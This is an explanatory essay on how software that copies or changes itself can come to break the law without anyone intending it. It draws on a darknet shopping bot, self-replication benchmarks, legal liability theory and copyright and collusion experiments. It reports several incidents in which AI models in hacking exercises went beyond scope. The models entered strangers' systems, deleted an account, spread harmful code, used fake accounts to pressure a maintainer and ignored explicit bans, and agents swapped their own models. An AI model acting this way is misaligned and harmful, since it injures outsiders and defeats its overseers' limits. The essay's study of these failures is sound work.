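# How copied and evolving software can come to break the law without anyone intending it

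## Software that copies itself or changes, and what it means for it to break the law

Some computer programs copy themselves. People copy others in very large numbers, and many programs change from one version to the next with little human review. Programs like these buy goods, send messages, store files and open accounts, so they can commit a *breach*, an act that would break the law if a person or company did it. A breach can happen without anyone planning it, since the makers may have wanted a lawful product and the program may have had no goal beyond its task. Such cases matter to lawyers because legal responsibility often depends on intent, and to engineers because every faithful copy of a program repeats its errors.

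### The shopping bot of 2014

In 2014 Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo, who work as the art collective !Mediengruppe Bitnik, wrote a program called the Random Darknet Shopper. Once a week it picked an item at random from Agora, an anonymous online black market, and paid for it from a budget of $100 in bitcoin. The seller posted the item to a gallery in St. Gallen, Switzerland, which displayed it. Most of the purchases were harmless. *When Thinking Machines Break the Law*, a January 2015 essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, lists fake Diesel jeans, trainers and a baseball cap with a hidden camera. But the program also bought ten ecstasy tablets and a fake Hungarian passport (a scan of one, according to the German museum ZKM). On 12 January 2015, the day after the show closed, the public prosecutor's office seized the work.

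It seems that no one here set out to buy drugs. The program chose items at random, so it was not searching for ecstasy, and the artists did not choose the tablets either. But they did choose the market, and anyone who buys from Agora every week for three months should expect contraband sooner or later. Techdirt's *Autonomous Bot Seized For Illegal Purchases* quotes a spokesman for Britain's National Crime Agency, who called the question of criminal culpability for a randomised purchase "very unusual". The spokesman said that buying ecstasy was obviously illegal in Britain, but that any criminal liability would depend on the case.

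No court answered the question. The Independent reported that the prosecutor dropped the matter because possessing the ecstasy had been a reasonable way to start a public debate, and because the interest of that debate outweighed a small risk to other people. This reasoning concerned the art and did not address intent, so Vice called the legal question untested. The authorities destroyed the tablets and returned everything else. Dazed reported that the bot's illegal purchases had also included counterfeit clothing, untaxed cigarettes and a set of fire brigade master keys, so the number of breaches also depends on which account is used.

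### Copies, variants and selection

The bot was one program running for one exhibition, with no copies to carry its errors elsewhere. Three years earlier, a Bitcoin developer had sketched a program that could spread its errors by copying itself. *StorJ* (Maxwell, 2011) describes a file-storage service that runs without an owner controlling it. Customers pay it in bitcoin for each day of storage and each download. The service uses that income to pay for its own server, and when it has money to spare, it rents another server and starts a second instance of itself there.

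The program cannot find new hosting companies by itself, so it invites people to sell it scripts for setting up on a new host. Whoever offers a script also puts up the cost. The original program, called the parent, then runs a series of tests on the new copy, called the child. If the child passes, the parent starts sending it customers, at first relaying their traffic so that it can monitor what the child does. The parent shuts down a child that fails to pay over a share of its profits or that draws complaints. A child that performs well becomes independent of the parent and can create children of its own.

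A *clone* is a copy meant to be identical to its parent, and a *variant* is a copy that differs, by accident or by design. Maxwell deliberately allows variants, since the service may accept new application code along with the set-up script when it spawns a child. A *generation* is one round of copying or updating that produces a version which can itself be copied or updated. A child passes on to its own children whatever it inherits from its parent, including faults. Maxwell expected mutations to accumulate this way until the service had improved, although no single instance could redesign itself.

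He trusted clones more than "mutant children" and suggested that the parent might hand over customers to each kind on different terms. He also saw a weakness in testing new code in a simulation, since it is very hard to stop the code from detecting the simulation and behaving well only there. Trusting clones more makes sense if the parent is sound, but a clone of a faulty parent has the same fault and gets less scrutiny.

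*Selection* is any process that keeps and copies some versions and drops others, and the *fitness measure* is the score or outcome that determines which are kept. For programs of this family, the measure is money. Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent*, a general account of them, explains that a child survives if it breaks even; otherwise it runs out of funds, and the hosting company deletes its account and the program with it. A program that improves enough outcompetes its peers and reproduces more.

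Maxwell's essay discusses the law only as a help to the service. Users' and investors' legal rights could protect an instance from fraud, and instances might form corporations to own their assets. Maxwell gives no rule about which files the service may store. A child instance that took money for storing unlawful files would therefore score as well as a law-abiding one, and slightly better if it saved the cost of checking, so the practice could spread without anyone intending it.

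### Where things stand in 2026

People can now download something close to Maxwell's sketch. An AI agent is a program built around an AI model that carries out tasks with little supervision. In February 2026, a developer known as Sigil presented an agent called Automaton as self-improving, self-replicating and able to run without a human operator. The project's description says, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing," and Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, also reports that the agent must earn enough to keep running. It is less clear how well Automaton does any of this, since the description comes from its maker. Spore.fun, an experiment in breeding AI agents, also tied reproduction to money. The academic paper *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes the same cycle of earning, paying, replicating and adapting, and notes that users have begun to try agents such as OpenClaw for trading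 and freelance work.

Software that changes itself is further along than software that copies itself. A *self-changing agent* alters its own memory, tools, workflow or model as it works, and such agents are in use. Some of the changes surprise the people who run the agents. In September, Collins (2026) reported in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* that agents in a testing lab had replaced their own underlying model without being told to. Software also writes a large part of other software. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the codebase of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes the company's expectation that each version of Claude could one day build the next. This is a forecast, but the human share of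 the work in each generation has plainly shrunk.

The evidence on self-copying comes from tests. *RepliBench*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, divides self-copying into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), obtaining money or computing power, setting up on new machines, and staying there. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model scored above 50% on 15 of 20 families of tasks. But the institute tested these abilities separately, never the whole process together, and every model failed the simulated bank identity check. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues concluded in the accompanying paper that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at that point but were improving rapidly.

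AI models' success rate on the simplified copying tests in AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% by mid-2025, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*, though AISI saw such gains only in controlled settings. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole process, from hacking to replication, on deliberately weak machines. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81%.

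In October, two Anthropic researchers, Zhou and Freeman (2026), wrote in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be only months away from copying themselves across cheap household devices. In their simplified test, the fairly large GLM-5.2 was the only freely downloadable model to complete the full cycle. They expect small models to catch up with it by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past pace.

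Critics attacked the headline at once. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists the limits, several of which Zhou and Freeman state themselves: the model that directed the copying ran on a separate server, the conditions were easier than real ones, and the date is a rough estimate. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports an objection from Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, that the researchers' own software had launched the agents and that the agents' instructions were to spread. Kurtzer has a point, because the test measured what models can do on request in a prepared network and gives little evidence of what they would do unasked or against real defences.

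Nolan writes that when small models left notes for later copies of themselves, their success rate at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. So copies can inherit lessons as well as code, and presumably they can inherit bad lessons just as easily.

Most copying does not require software that can copy itself. A company that installs one agent for ten thousand customers has made ten thousand clones, and its next routine update creates a new generation. Such software comes to break the law in much the same ways whether a person or the program starts the copying or the update.

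### Breaking the law without a guilty mind

Criminal law usually separates the forbidden act from the state of mind behind it, the "guilty mind". *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, cites the Model Penal Code, an American template for criminal statutes, under which a person can act purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. The first three depend, respectively, on what the person was aiming at, what they were aware of, and which risk they consciously disregarded. A person can be negligent without ever noticing the risk, if a reasonable person would have noticed it. Strict liability does not require fault, so someone can be liable for a harm however careful they were.

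An act can therefore be unlawful even if nobody wanted it to happen. The two artists seem closest to reckless on the Code's scale, since they must have known what Agora sells, though a Swiss court would have used its own categories. The program does not clearly fit anywhere on the scale.

Legislators have started to address this gap by comparing the software with a human being. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a 2025 Rhode Island bill that would make developers of certain AI models strictly liable for some injuries to third parties if the model did something that would be negligence, a crime or an intentional tort (a deliberate civil wrong) had an adult of sound mind done it. Kolt (2026) notes in *Superintelligence and Law* that California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act likewise refer to conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. The definition of a breach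 uses the same comparison.

The comparison is harder to make when the offence itself includes a state of mind. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of the misdemeanour of making a false or misleading written statement to obtain property. A human commits it only by knowing that the statement is false or by being reckless about whether it is. If an AI agent sends such a statement to a thousand customers, one can try to establish what the agent "knew". O'Keefe and colleagues suggest treating any information in the agent's input as known to it, reading the reasoning it wrote down before acting, or examining the model's inner workings. None of these methods is reliable on its own. For example, the written reasoning may not reflect what actually produced the act.

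Another option is to ignore the agent's state of mind. An agent that never makes false statements when trying to obtain someone's property then complies with this law. The article suggests counting an offence when the agent did the forbidden thing and a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. This reading is more useful for anyone who has to count breaches, because acts leave records. However, it will sometimes count an act as an offence when a court would acquit an honest but careless person who did the same thing.

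Kolt reaches a similar conclusion through a practical example. He describes a start-up whose founder sets a team of AI agents to work unsupervised. One agent collects material from websites, perhaps against their terms of service. Another borrows from patent databases for a prototype. A third writes glowing forecasts for investors, which may amount to fraudulent misrepresentation. The founder asked for none of this, and it may be difficult to hold the founder liable. The agents are not legal persons, but their acts still either comply with the law or violate it. In that sense, Kolt argues, agents are "de facto subjects of law" whatever their legal status. Who is responsible for a violation is a separate question.

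O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law should place duties directly on AI agents, and should require developers to build agents that obey a broad set of laws, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. Such an agent would be loyal to the person it works for only within the law, and would refuse illegal orders. It would have duties without rights, so it would not need to be a legal person.

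The case for building obedience to the law into software is strongest where punishment does not work. Schneier had pointed out in his essay on the shopping bot that the legal system mostly catches offenders afterwards and relies on the threat of punishment to deter the rest, and that it is unclear what fining a machine would mean. Suing the people behind the agent helps, but immunity rules often protect governments and their staff from such suits.

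O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an agent can have legal duties even if it is a tool. Some object that we blame the stabber and not the knife, but they reply that if a knife could sense a coming murder and pull in its own blade, the law could reasonably demand that it do so. Their proposal also increases the burden on makers and users, who must ensure that the agent follows the law, although others worry that talk of an agent's duties excuses its makers.

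The practical doubt is harder to dismiss. In 2025, OpenAI's published rules for its models already required them to comply with applicable laws, but O'Keefe and colleagues still called it unclear how well deployed systems did so. Software that copies itself or changes poses a further difficulty. Its obedience to the law has to come from some part of the program, whether a rule, a trained habit or an instruction. Any such part is a *legal constraint*, and like every other part it can be wrong from the start, go out of date, or get lost when a later version is made.

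### Starting faults and drift

A *starting fault* is an error in the first version, which every faithful copy inherits. It may lie in the *brief*, the instructions from makers or users that set out the program's goal, its limits and the facts about its situation. It may also come from a statute that the developers misread. The shopping bot had a starting fault. Its brief was to shop on a black market, with a limit on price but apparently none on drugs, and its last purchase was as risky as its first.

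*Drift* is an unintended rise, over copies, versions or time, in the share of a program's acts that are breaches. Copying can multiply the harm without drift, because the share can stay the same. Suppose an agent that chases unpaid bills sends 1,000 messages a day, and 20 of them (2%) are unlawful because its developers misread the rules on debt collection. Ten thousand clones doing the same work commit 200,000 breaches a day, but the share is still 2%.

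Now suppose the company moves half of the clones to a country that forbids 10% of the messages in addition to the original 2%. Those clones break the law 12% of the time, and the average over all the clones rises from 2% to 7%. This is drift, even though the code hasn't changed. A new statute at home, or an update that weakened one of the agent's legal constraints, could have the same effect overnight.

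The two can also occur in sequence. If developers build in the assumption that only one country's law applies, the error is present from the first day but does no damage until a copy runs in another country. Agents that can move between hosts make this more likely, and Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that such mobility weakens regulation that depends on knowing who or where the operator is.

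Which check can find a fault depends on how the fault arose. Comparing a clone with its parent will never reveal a fault the parent started with, because both have it, so somebody has to test the parent against the law. That test can miss drift, since the first version may have been lawful where and when it was built. Comparing versions also finds nothing if the law has changed and the program has not.

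Error can enter at five points:

| Where error enters | What goes wrong | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | The instructions omit a limit or contain a false fact | Starting fault |
| Construction | Developers misread a law or translate it badly into behaviour | Starting fault |
| Jurisdiction | A copy follows the wrong country's law, or an old version of the right one | Drift, as copies spread and laws change |
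| Copying | A copy loses or garbles part of a legal constraint | Drift, if later copies inherit the damage |
| Change | An update, selection or the agent itself weakens a legal constraint | Drift, from one generation to the next |

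## Writing the brief: how vague or false instructions lead to unlawful acts

The brief is the first place an error can enter, and usually the easiest place to correct one, since someone only has to rewrite a few sentences. A complete brief states the goal and the legal limits, meaning the acts the program must avoid even when they would help it reach the goal. It also states what the program is authorized to do, such as which accounts, machines and money it may use and what it may promise on its user's behalf. Finally, it gives true facts about the situation, such as where the customers live, or whether a computer system is real or a practice copy.

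Suppose a company uses an agent to collect unpaid bills. If the company gives it a vague goal, such as getting the best results, the agent has to choose something it can measure, probably money collected, and threats bring in money. If the company leaves out the legal limits, the agent follows whatever habits its training produced. If nobody defines the scope, the agent tends to treat anything it can reach as permitted, so it may contact a debtor's employer because the address is in the database. If the customer list is out of date, even a polite agent will demand money from people who have already paid.

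A new employee with equally thin instructions might do no better. For a missing legal limit, researchers have compared people and programs directly.

### Instructions that leave out the law

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) gave agents a folder of 200 photographs and asked them to choose one for a commercial use, either the front page of a hiking website, T-shirts and caps, or the cover of a pitch to investors. Half were public-domain photographs from the US National Park Service, and half were copyrighted photographs from a commercial picture library. The researchers matched the two halves for subject and quality and excluded visible watermarks, so the only reliable way to tell them apart was to open the data file with each picture's copyright notice. A lawful choice was always available, and agents completed the task itself in more than 98% of runs.

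The researchers worded each task in four ways. The neutral version did not mention copyright. In another, they asked the agent to make sure that the user could use the picture under US copyright law. In the hurried version, they asked it to finish the job as soon as possible. In the dismissive version, they added to the hurried request that the agent should not worry about whether the user had the right to use the picture. The researchers ran 11 models 240 times on every combination of task and wording. They also gave the tasks to 176 online participants, who did not know that the study was about copyright.

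These are the shares of website runs, for five of the models and for people, that ended with a copyrighted picture:

| | Neutral | Told to respect copyright | Hurried | Hurried and told not to worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35.7% | 0.0% | 33.3% | 46.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38.3% | 10.8% | 40.0% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.6% | 10.0% | 41.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o | 43.3% | 16.7% | 46.7% | 35.8% |
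| Llama-4-Maverick | 45.0% | 18.3% | 47.9% | 52.1% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 49.6% | 24.2% | 53.3% | 64.6% |

Half of the pictures are under copyright, so an agent that picks by appearance alone will infringe about 50% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's infringement rate of 39.6% in the neutral condition therefore suggests that it deliberately chose a lawful picture in only about a fifth of its runs, and Llama-4-Scout did no better than chance.

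Mentioning copyright cut every model's violation rate by more than half. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 39.6% to 10.0%, so it could already tell which pictures were lawful and mostly had not checked. People improved more, from about 36% across the three tasks to zero on two of them and 6.6% on the third. But there were only about fifteen people for each combination of task and wording, so the 6.6% represents one person, and the true human rate could easily be a few per cent. The careful wording also required the agent to explain why its choice complied with copyright law, which gave it a reason to open the data file first. The experiment does not separate the effect of the reminder from that of the required explanation, but a brief can include both.

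The researchers read 100 of the failed runs, from GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and Qwen-3VL. In about 45% of them, the agent never opened the copyright data. It saw that the picture suited the purpose and submitted it. In about 25%, the agent checked but chose a copyrighted picture anyway. Some of these agents reasoned that the user must have cleared the rights already, because the picture was in the project folder. Others noted that a picture was off limits, looked through many more, and lost track of which was which. In only about 10% of the failures did the agent acknowledge the legal risk and put the user's wishes first. The remaining 20% varied and included agents that reasoned about files that did not exist. Most of these breaches look like carelessness, though the sample is small and the researchers call the analysis exploratory.

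The dismissive wording differs from the hurried one by a single sentence, so the last two columns of the table show that sentence's effect. It halved Claude 4.5 Opus's infringement rate. With the dismissive wording, all seven proprietary models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, infringed less often than with the neutral wording. All four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, infringed more often. Hui and colleagues suggest that any mention of copyright, even a dismissive one, may make the proprietary models more careful. If so, a brief that says nothing about the law is riskier with these models than one that tells them to ignore it.

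People responded to the dismissive wording much as the open-weight models did. The human rate rose to between 46% and 50%, about what one would expect from people who had stopped checking the licences. Llama-4-Scout's 64.6% is harder to explain, because ignoring the licences should raise the rate only to 50%. Perhaps the model slightly preferred the commercial photographs, even though the photographs had been matched.

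A model also needs the relevant facts to follow its instructions well. When the researchers removed the copyright notices, GPT-4o's rate on the website task rose from 43.3% to 52.8% under the neutral wording, and from 16.7% to 25.4% under the wording that mentioned copyright. It would have been sensible to ask the user where the pictures came from, but the task called for a picture.

The researchers tested models released between May 2024 and December 2025, which are old by now, and newer ones may well do better. OpenAI's models improved slowly, with the average over all tasks and wordings falling from 36.2% for GPT-4o to 32.3% for GPT-5.1 and 30.6% for GPT-5.2.

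### Goals with nothing around them

Nobody in the copyright experiment meant the brief to be a trap, but outside the laboratory people sometimes prefer a vague brief because it lets them profit from an act they would not order. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues tested this in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, published in *Nature* in 2025 as *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In the basic task, participants reported the result of a die roll and earned more for higher numbers. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95% of reports were honest.

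Other participants delegated the reporting to a program. Those who had to write explicit rules, such as which number to report after rolling a three, stayed honest about 75% of the time. Others only set a goal on a dial that ran from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, and their honesty rate was between 12% and 16%. The dial let people get false reports without asking for them. In criminal law, someone who turns the dial to profit is probably reckless, although they could truthfully say they never told the program to lie.

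In further studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, which the researchers gave to human agents and language models. Most human agents refused fully dishonest instructions, even though refusing cost them money, while the models usually complied. When the researchers added warnings, a general appeal to ethics helped less than an explicit ban, placed in the user's message, on misreporting in that particular task. Even that ban did not always work. The models in these studies predate the current ones, so their rate of compliance may be out of date, but the finding about people and vague goals does not depend on the model.

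Small differences in how someone words a goal can also matter, even if the writer thinks the versions mean the same thing. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer studied this in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first circulated in 2024. In their simulated market, two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 sold competing products and set their prices each round. Each agent was told to maximise its owner's long-run profit. It saw the past prices and its own profits, and could leave notes for its next round. The agents could not communicate and their instructions did not mention cooperation, but prices still settled above the competitive level.

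One version of the instructions warned the agent not to do anything that would undermine profitability. Another encouraged it to experiment and reminded it that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Agents set high prices under both versions, but those given the warning set clearly higher ones, often close to what a monopolist would charge. They also wrote more in their notes about avoiding a price war, which may explain the difference.

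It is doubtful whether this breaks the law. Under American law, competitors who keep prices high generally act illegally only if they have agreed to do so, and two sellers who independently decide not to start a price war have made no agreement. Customers pay much the same whether or not the sellers have agreed. An instruction to obey competition law might therefore change nothing, and an owner who does not want cartel prices would have to forbid them explicitly.

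The weakness extends beyond GPT-4 and beyond tacit understandings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) mentions that a much newer model, Claude Fable 5, found justifications for price-fixing in a simulated business, even though it had earlier called the practice unethical.

### False facts: the exercise that was not a simulation

Most of Anthropic's assessment concerns four incidents in which the brief was false. In each, a Claude model was working on a hacking exercise built by an outside partner. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also did not list the systems the model was allowed to attack. In seven runs, models entered computer systems that belonged to outsiders.

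Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that Claude Opus 4.7 could not find what it was looking for at its fictional target company and then came across a real company with nearly the same name. It downloaded user records and deleted an account. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it, all probably run by security firms that test new software. An unreleased research model broke into machines near its target and stopped when it recognised a real company's name. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally put its target out of reach and tried to abandon the exercise, but the command for doing so did not work, and the model ended up inside a stranger's machine.

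Such cases seem to be rare. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that the company builds into its released products.

A person who did these things would normally have committed an offence, but a false brief can be a defence. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, for example, unauthorised access is a crime only if the intruder knows it is unauthorised, and an employee whose manager said everything on the network was simulated may not know that. So it matters whether the models had signs that the systems were real.

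In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet around them was simulated. By September it had changed its mind and regretted drawing such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. Its researchers had since shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be probable signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled such signs as real at about 1% of its steps. For the research model the figures were 66% and 31%, but these covered only the period when it was actively investigating whether its surroundings were real.

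The models were therefore able to recognise the signs. Anthropic concluded that they had reasoned with a bias towards continuing the task and had been reckless about possible harm. That conclusion moves part of the blame from the brief to the models, although without the false statement they would have had no false account to defend. The conclusion fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission, since it could reach the company's website from the exercise and the name matched.

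The researchers then replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence to find out which corrections would have helped. When they gave Mythos 5 stronger technical signs that it was on the real internet, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. It stopped using its original route entirely only when the researchers inserted a line stating that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to do the same thing.

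Opus 4.7 responded similarly to permission. An official record showing that the company was a genuine business made no difference, because the model already accepted that it was. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model engaged with the system from 69% to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining cases involved only reading. A firmer prohibition in the user's message cut the share to zero.

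The timing of an instruction mattered too. The researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came right before its next step, but in only 40% when it had taken three further steps since the reminder. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, with the model's own recent activity outweighing an earlier instruction.

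Two of the incidents also suggest that a brief should include a way to give up, which is easy to forget when writing one. The research model had lost its target when the exercise automatically shut that machine down. In replays, the researchers added an instruction that it could end the task, without penalty, if the environment had failed. It then gave up every time within four steps of losing the target. When they started the replay later, with the model already reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten steps only 40% of the time. Without such an exit, the model's good behaviour was unreliable. In the actual incident it had stopped on recognising a real company, but when the researchers replayed that moment, it stopped in only 5.5% of attempts.

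### Telling the truth partway through

If a false statement helped to cause these breaches, a true one might prevent them. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was able to test this on an incident of its own. In July 2026 it gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately enabled. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

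Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated persona. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether correcting this would have stopped the model from submitting the code. A model can process only so much text at once, so during long tasks software periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the submission, removed its misleading language and added up to 16 truthful statements. These suggested or declared that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. The researchers then let Mythos 5 continue, with simulated responses so that nothing reached the outside world.

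Even with all 16 true statements in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every one of 25 replays. When the researchers asked it directly, though, about four statements were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Because the model could answer correctly and still do the opposite while working, an operator who checks a brief by asking the agent whether it has understood would learn very little from the reply.

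A prohibition worked much better than the 16 facts. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 replays, though even 3 is worrying when the order is explicit.

These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one plain statement about the public internet was enough to divert Mythos 5 from its route. The placement and timing of the information may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the most recent result, when the model was only about to commit to its plan. The institute put its statements in a summary, after the model had been pursuing the maintainer for some time. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that instructions about scope would often come in the user's or operator's message rather than in a summary. The replay therefore tests a late correction to a brief, and an accurate brief at the outset might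 have worked better.

The institute also ran a broader test of 100 simulated exercises, each with a brief that defined the scope and a named target within it. Mythos 5 still tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, but it usually wrote that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it may behave differently in a real system.

Newer Claude models did far better, with rates of 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. It is unclear how much of this is real improvement, because the newer models more often suspected that their conduct was being tested. In Anthropic's own simulated version of the problem, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

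### How much a better brief can repair

A better brief helps most when the program can act lawfully but nobody has asked it to. In the clearest case, Copyright-Bench, one added instruction removed about three quarters of Gemini 3 Pro's breaches on the website task, with almost no downside. The replays suggest that it is unwise to rely on the program to work out the legal consequences of a fact. Someone who knows that a company is real should therefore state both that fact and that the agent must not enter the company's systems. On long tasks, they should repeat the limit shortly before the agent acts, and they should allow the agent to stop if it cannot finish lawfully.

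Better wording alone has not prevented every violation. If a web-design firm's agent built 10,000 websites at Gemini 3 Pro's best rate, it would still publish about 1,000 infringing pictures. That is much better than nearly 4,000, but still too many to rely on the brief alone. A rule outside the model could block any picture whose copyright notice the agent has not read. The replays of Mythos 5 give a stronger reason for such controls. If a model attacks a stranger after being directly ordered not to, its users cannot fix that by writing more clearly.

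A brief also contains only the limits its writer thought of. The reminder about copyright was short because the models could already interpret a copyright notice and the researchers knew which law was relevant. A small business that sets up an agent to collect debts may not know that the law restricts when it can phone people. Developers can give the agent the text of the relevant statutes, or train it on ethical conduct so that less depends on the brief. Either way, someone has to work out what the law requires of the program in practice, and they can get that wrong too.

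## Turning law into program behaviour: errors in the first version

Suppose a company that collects debts for other firms in the United States wants to build legal constraints into its software agent. The main federal statute, the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act of 1977, bars a collector from contacting a debtor at a time the collector knows, or should know, is inconvenient. Unless the collector knows otherwise, it must assume that convenient times are after 8 a.m. and before 9 p.m. where the debtor is. A person can follow this rule using ordinary judgment, but a developer who builds it into a program has to make several decisions, and a mistake in any of them becomes a fault in the first version.

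Developers must first decide which provisions to include. A developer who reads only the debt-collection act will miss a separate federal statute on telephone calls, which generally requires consent before anyone calls with an artificial voice. The US telecoms regulator ruled in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial. So an agent that calls only during the hours the debt-collection act allows could still break the law every time it calls someone who never consented.

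Vague legal terms can also cause errors. A law may forbid contact at times a collector "should know" are inconvenient, but no database has a column for those times. Programmers may be tempted to drop the phrase and keep only the specific hours in the law, because a program can compute those.

Developers can also make mistakes when they code a legal limit that is already a number. Under a regulation that took effect in 2021, a collector who calls more than seven times in seven consecutive days about one debt is presumed to be breaking the law. If the developer resets the counter every Monday, the agent can make fourteen calls in four days, seven over a weekend and seven on Monday and Tuesday, and the program's log will show no violation.

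The permitted hours also have exceptions. If a debtor has told the company that she works nights and sleeps until 2 p.m., a call at 10 a.m. is a breach. If the program has no field for this, her request will stay in the notes of an earlier call, which the code does not read.

Finally, the developer has to decide what the program does when data are missing. Suppose a debtor's phone number has a New York area code, but she may have moved to California. If she has, a call at 8:30 a.m. New York time would wake her at 5:30. Under the regulator's official commentary, the collector should pick an hour that is convenient in every place where the debtor might be. A developer who has not read the commentary will probably use the area code, because the program needs some time zone and the area code is always there.

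### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

These decisions would matter less if programmers all made them the same way. *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, a paper presented at Stanford in April 2013, tested whether they do, using the speed limit, a law that seems to need no interpretation. Its authors, Greg Conti, Woodrow Hartzog, Lisa Shay and John Nelson (Robohub, 2013), recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers, each working alone, to write a program that would count the violations and issue mock tickets.

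The researchers told one group of programmers to enforce the letter of the law and another to enforce its intent. The third group received a written specification that had been through legal review. The results ranged from no tickets to one ticket for every sensor reading above the limit, according to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, a blog post about the experiment. The specification narrowed the differences within its group but did not eliminate them.

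Much of the spread comes from one question, which is how long a driver has to be over the limit for it to count as one offence. Suppose a sensor takes a reading every second on a road with a limit of 50 mph. The car travels at 52 mph for 90 seconds, slows to 49 for two seconds, and then travels at 53 for a minute. Four reasonable programmers could issue very different numbers of tickets:

| What counts as one offence | Tickets |
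|---|---|
| Each reading above the limit | 150 |
| Each unbroken stretch above the limit | 2 |
| Each stretch, ignoring gaps of under ten seconds | 1 |
| Only speeds more than 5 mph above the limit | 0 |

Under the first rule, the number of tickets depends on how often the sensor takes readings as well as on the driving. A sensor that takes ten readings a second would produce 1,500 tickets for the same journey. The second rule has the same problem to a lesser degree. A sensor that takes a reading every five seconds would probably miss the brief dip and produce one ticket. Legislators had little reason to specify how to count violations when the only enforcer was a police officer who stopped the car once.

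The programmers were automating enforcement, but the developer of a self-driving car faces similar choices. Police often ignore a driver who is a few miles an hour over the limit. A developer who copies that tolerance into the car mistakes the officer's discretion for permission, and every clone of the car will speed whenever the road is clear. Setting the car to exactly the limit doesn't work either. Practical Ethics mentions that hills pushed the test car over the limit even when its cruise control was set to the limit, so a car that must never speed has to aim lower.

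### Adding a lawyer

One possible remedy is to put a lawyer on the team. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) observed 15 small teams turning part of the US Bankruptcy Code into a tool for advising the public. Nine teams had one or two computer scientists, mostly students, and the other six paired a computer scientist with a law student.

The extract covered debts from fraud, child support and similar obligations, and student loans, three kinds of debt that usually survive bankruptcy. Courts agree that each debt has to be considered separately, so this part of the task was unambiguous. Even so, 13 of the 15 tools got it wrong. Some teams thought the three items depended on each other, and their tools let a fraudster escape a debt by enrolling as a student. One participant said this didn't seem right, but the team trusted its reading of the text. Other tools stopped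 asking questions as soon as the user mentioned child support, so that user would never learn about relief from student loans.

Only one of the six mixed teams produced a correct structure, compared with one of the nine others. These numbers are too small to show that lawyers don't help, but they show that adding one doesn't guarantee a correct structure. Several of the law students explained the statute correctly but then left part of it out of the outline they wrote for their partner, such as whether the program should continue or stop after a "yes". The programmers treated the outline as final, even when the law student later asked aloud for something different. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing.

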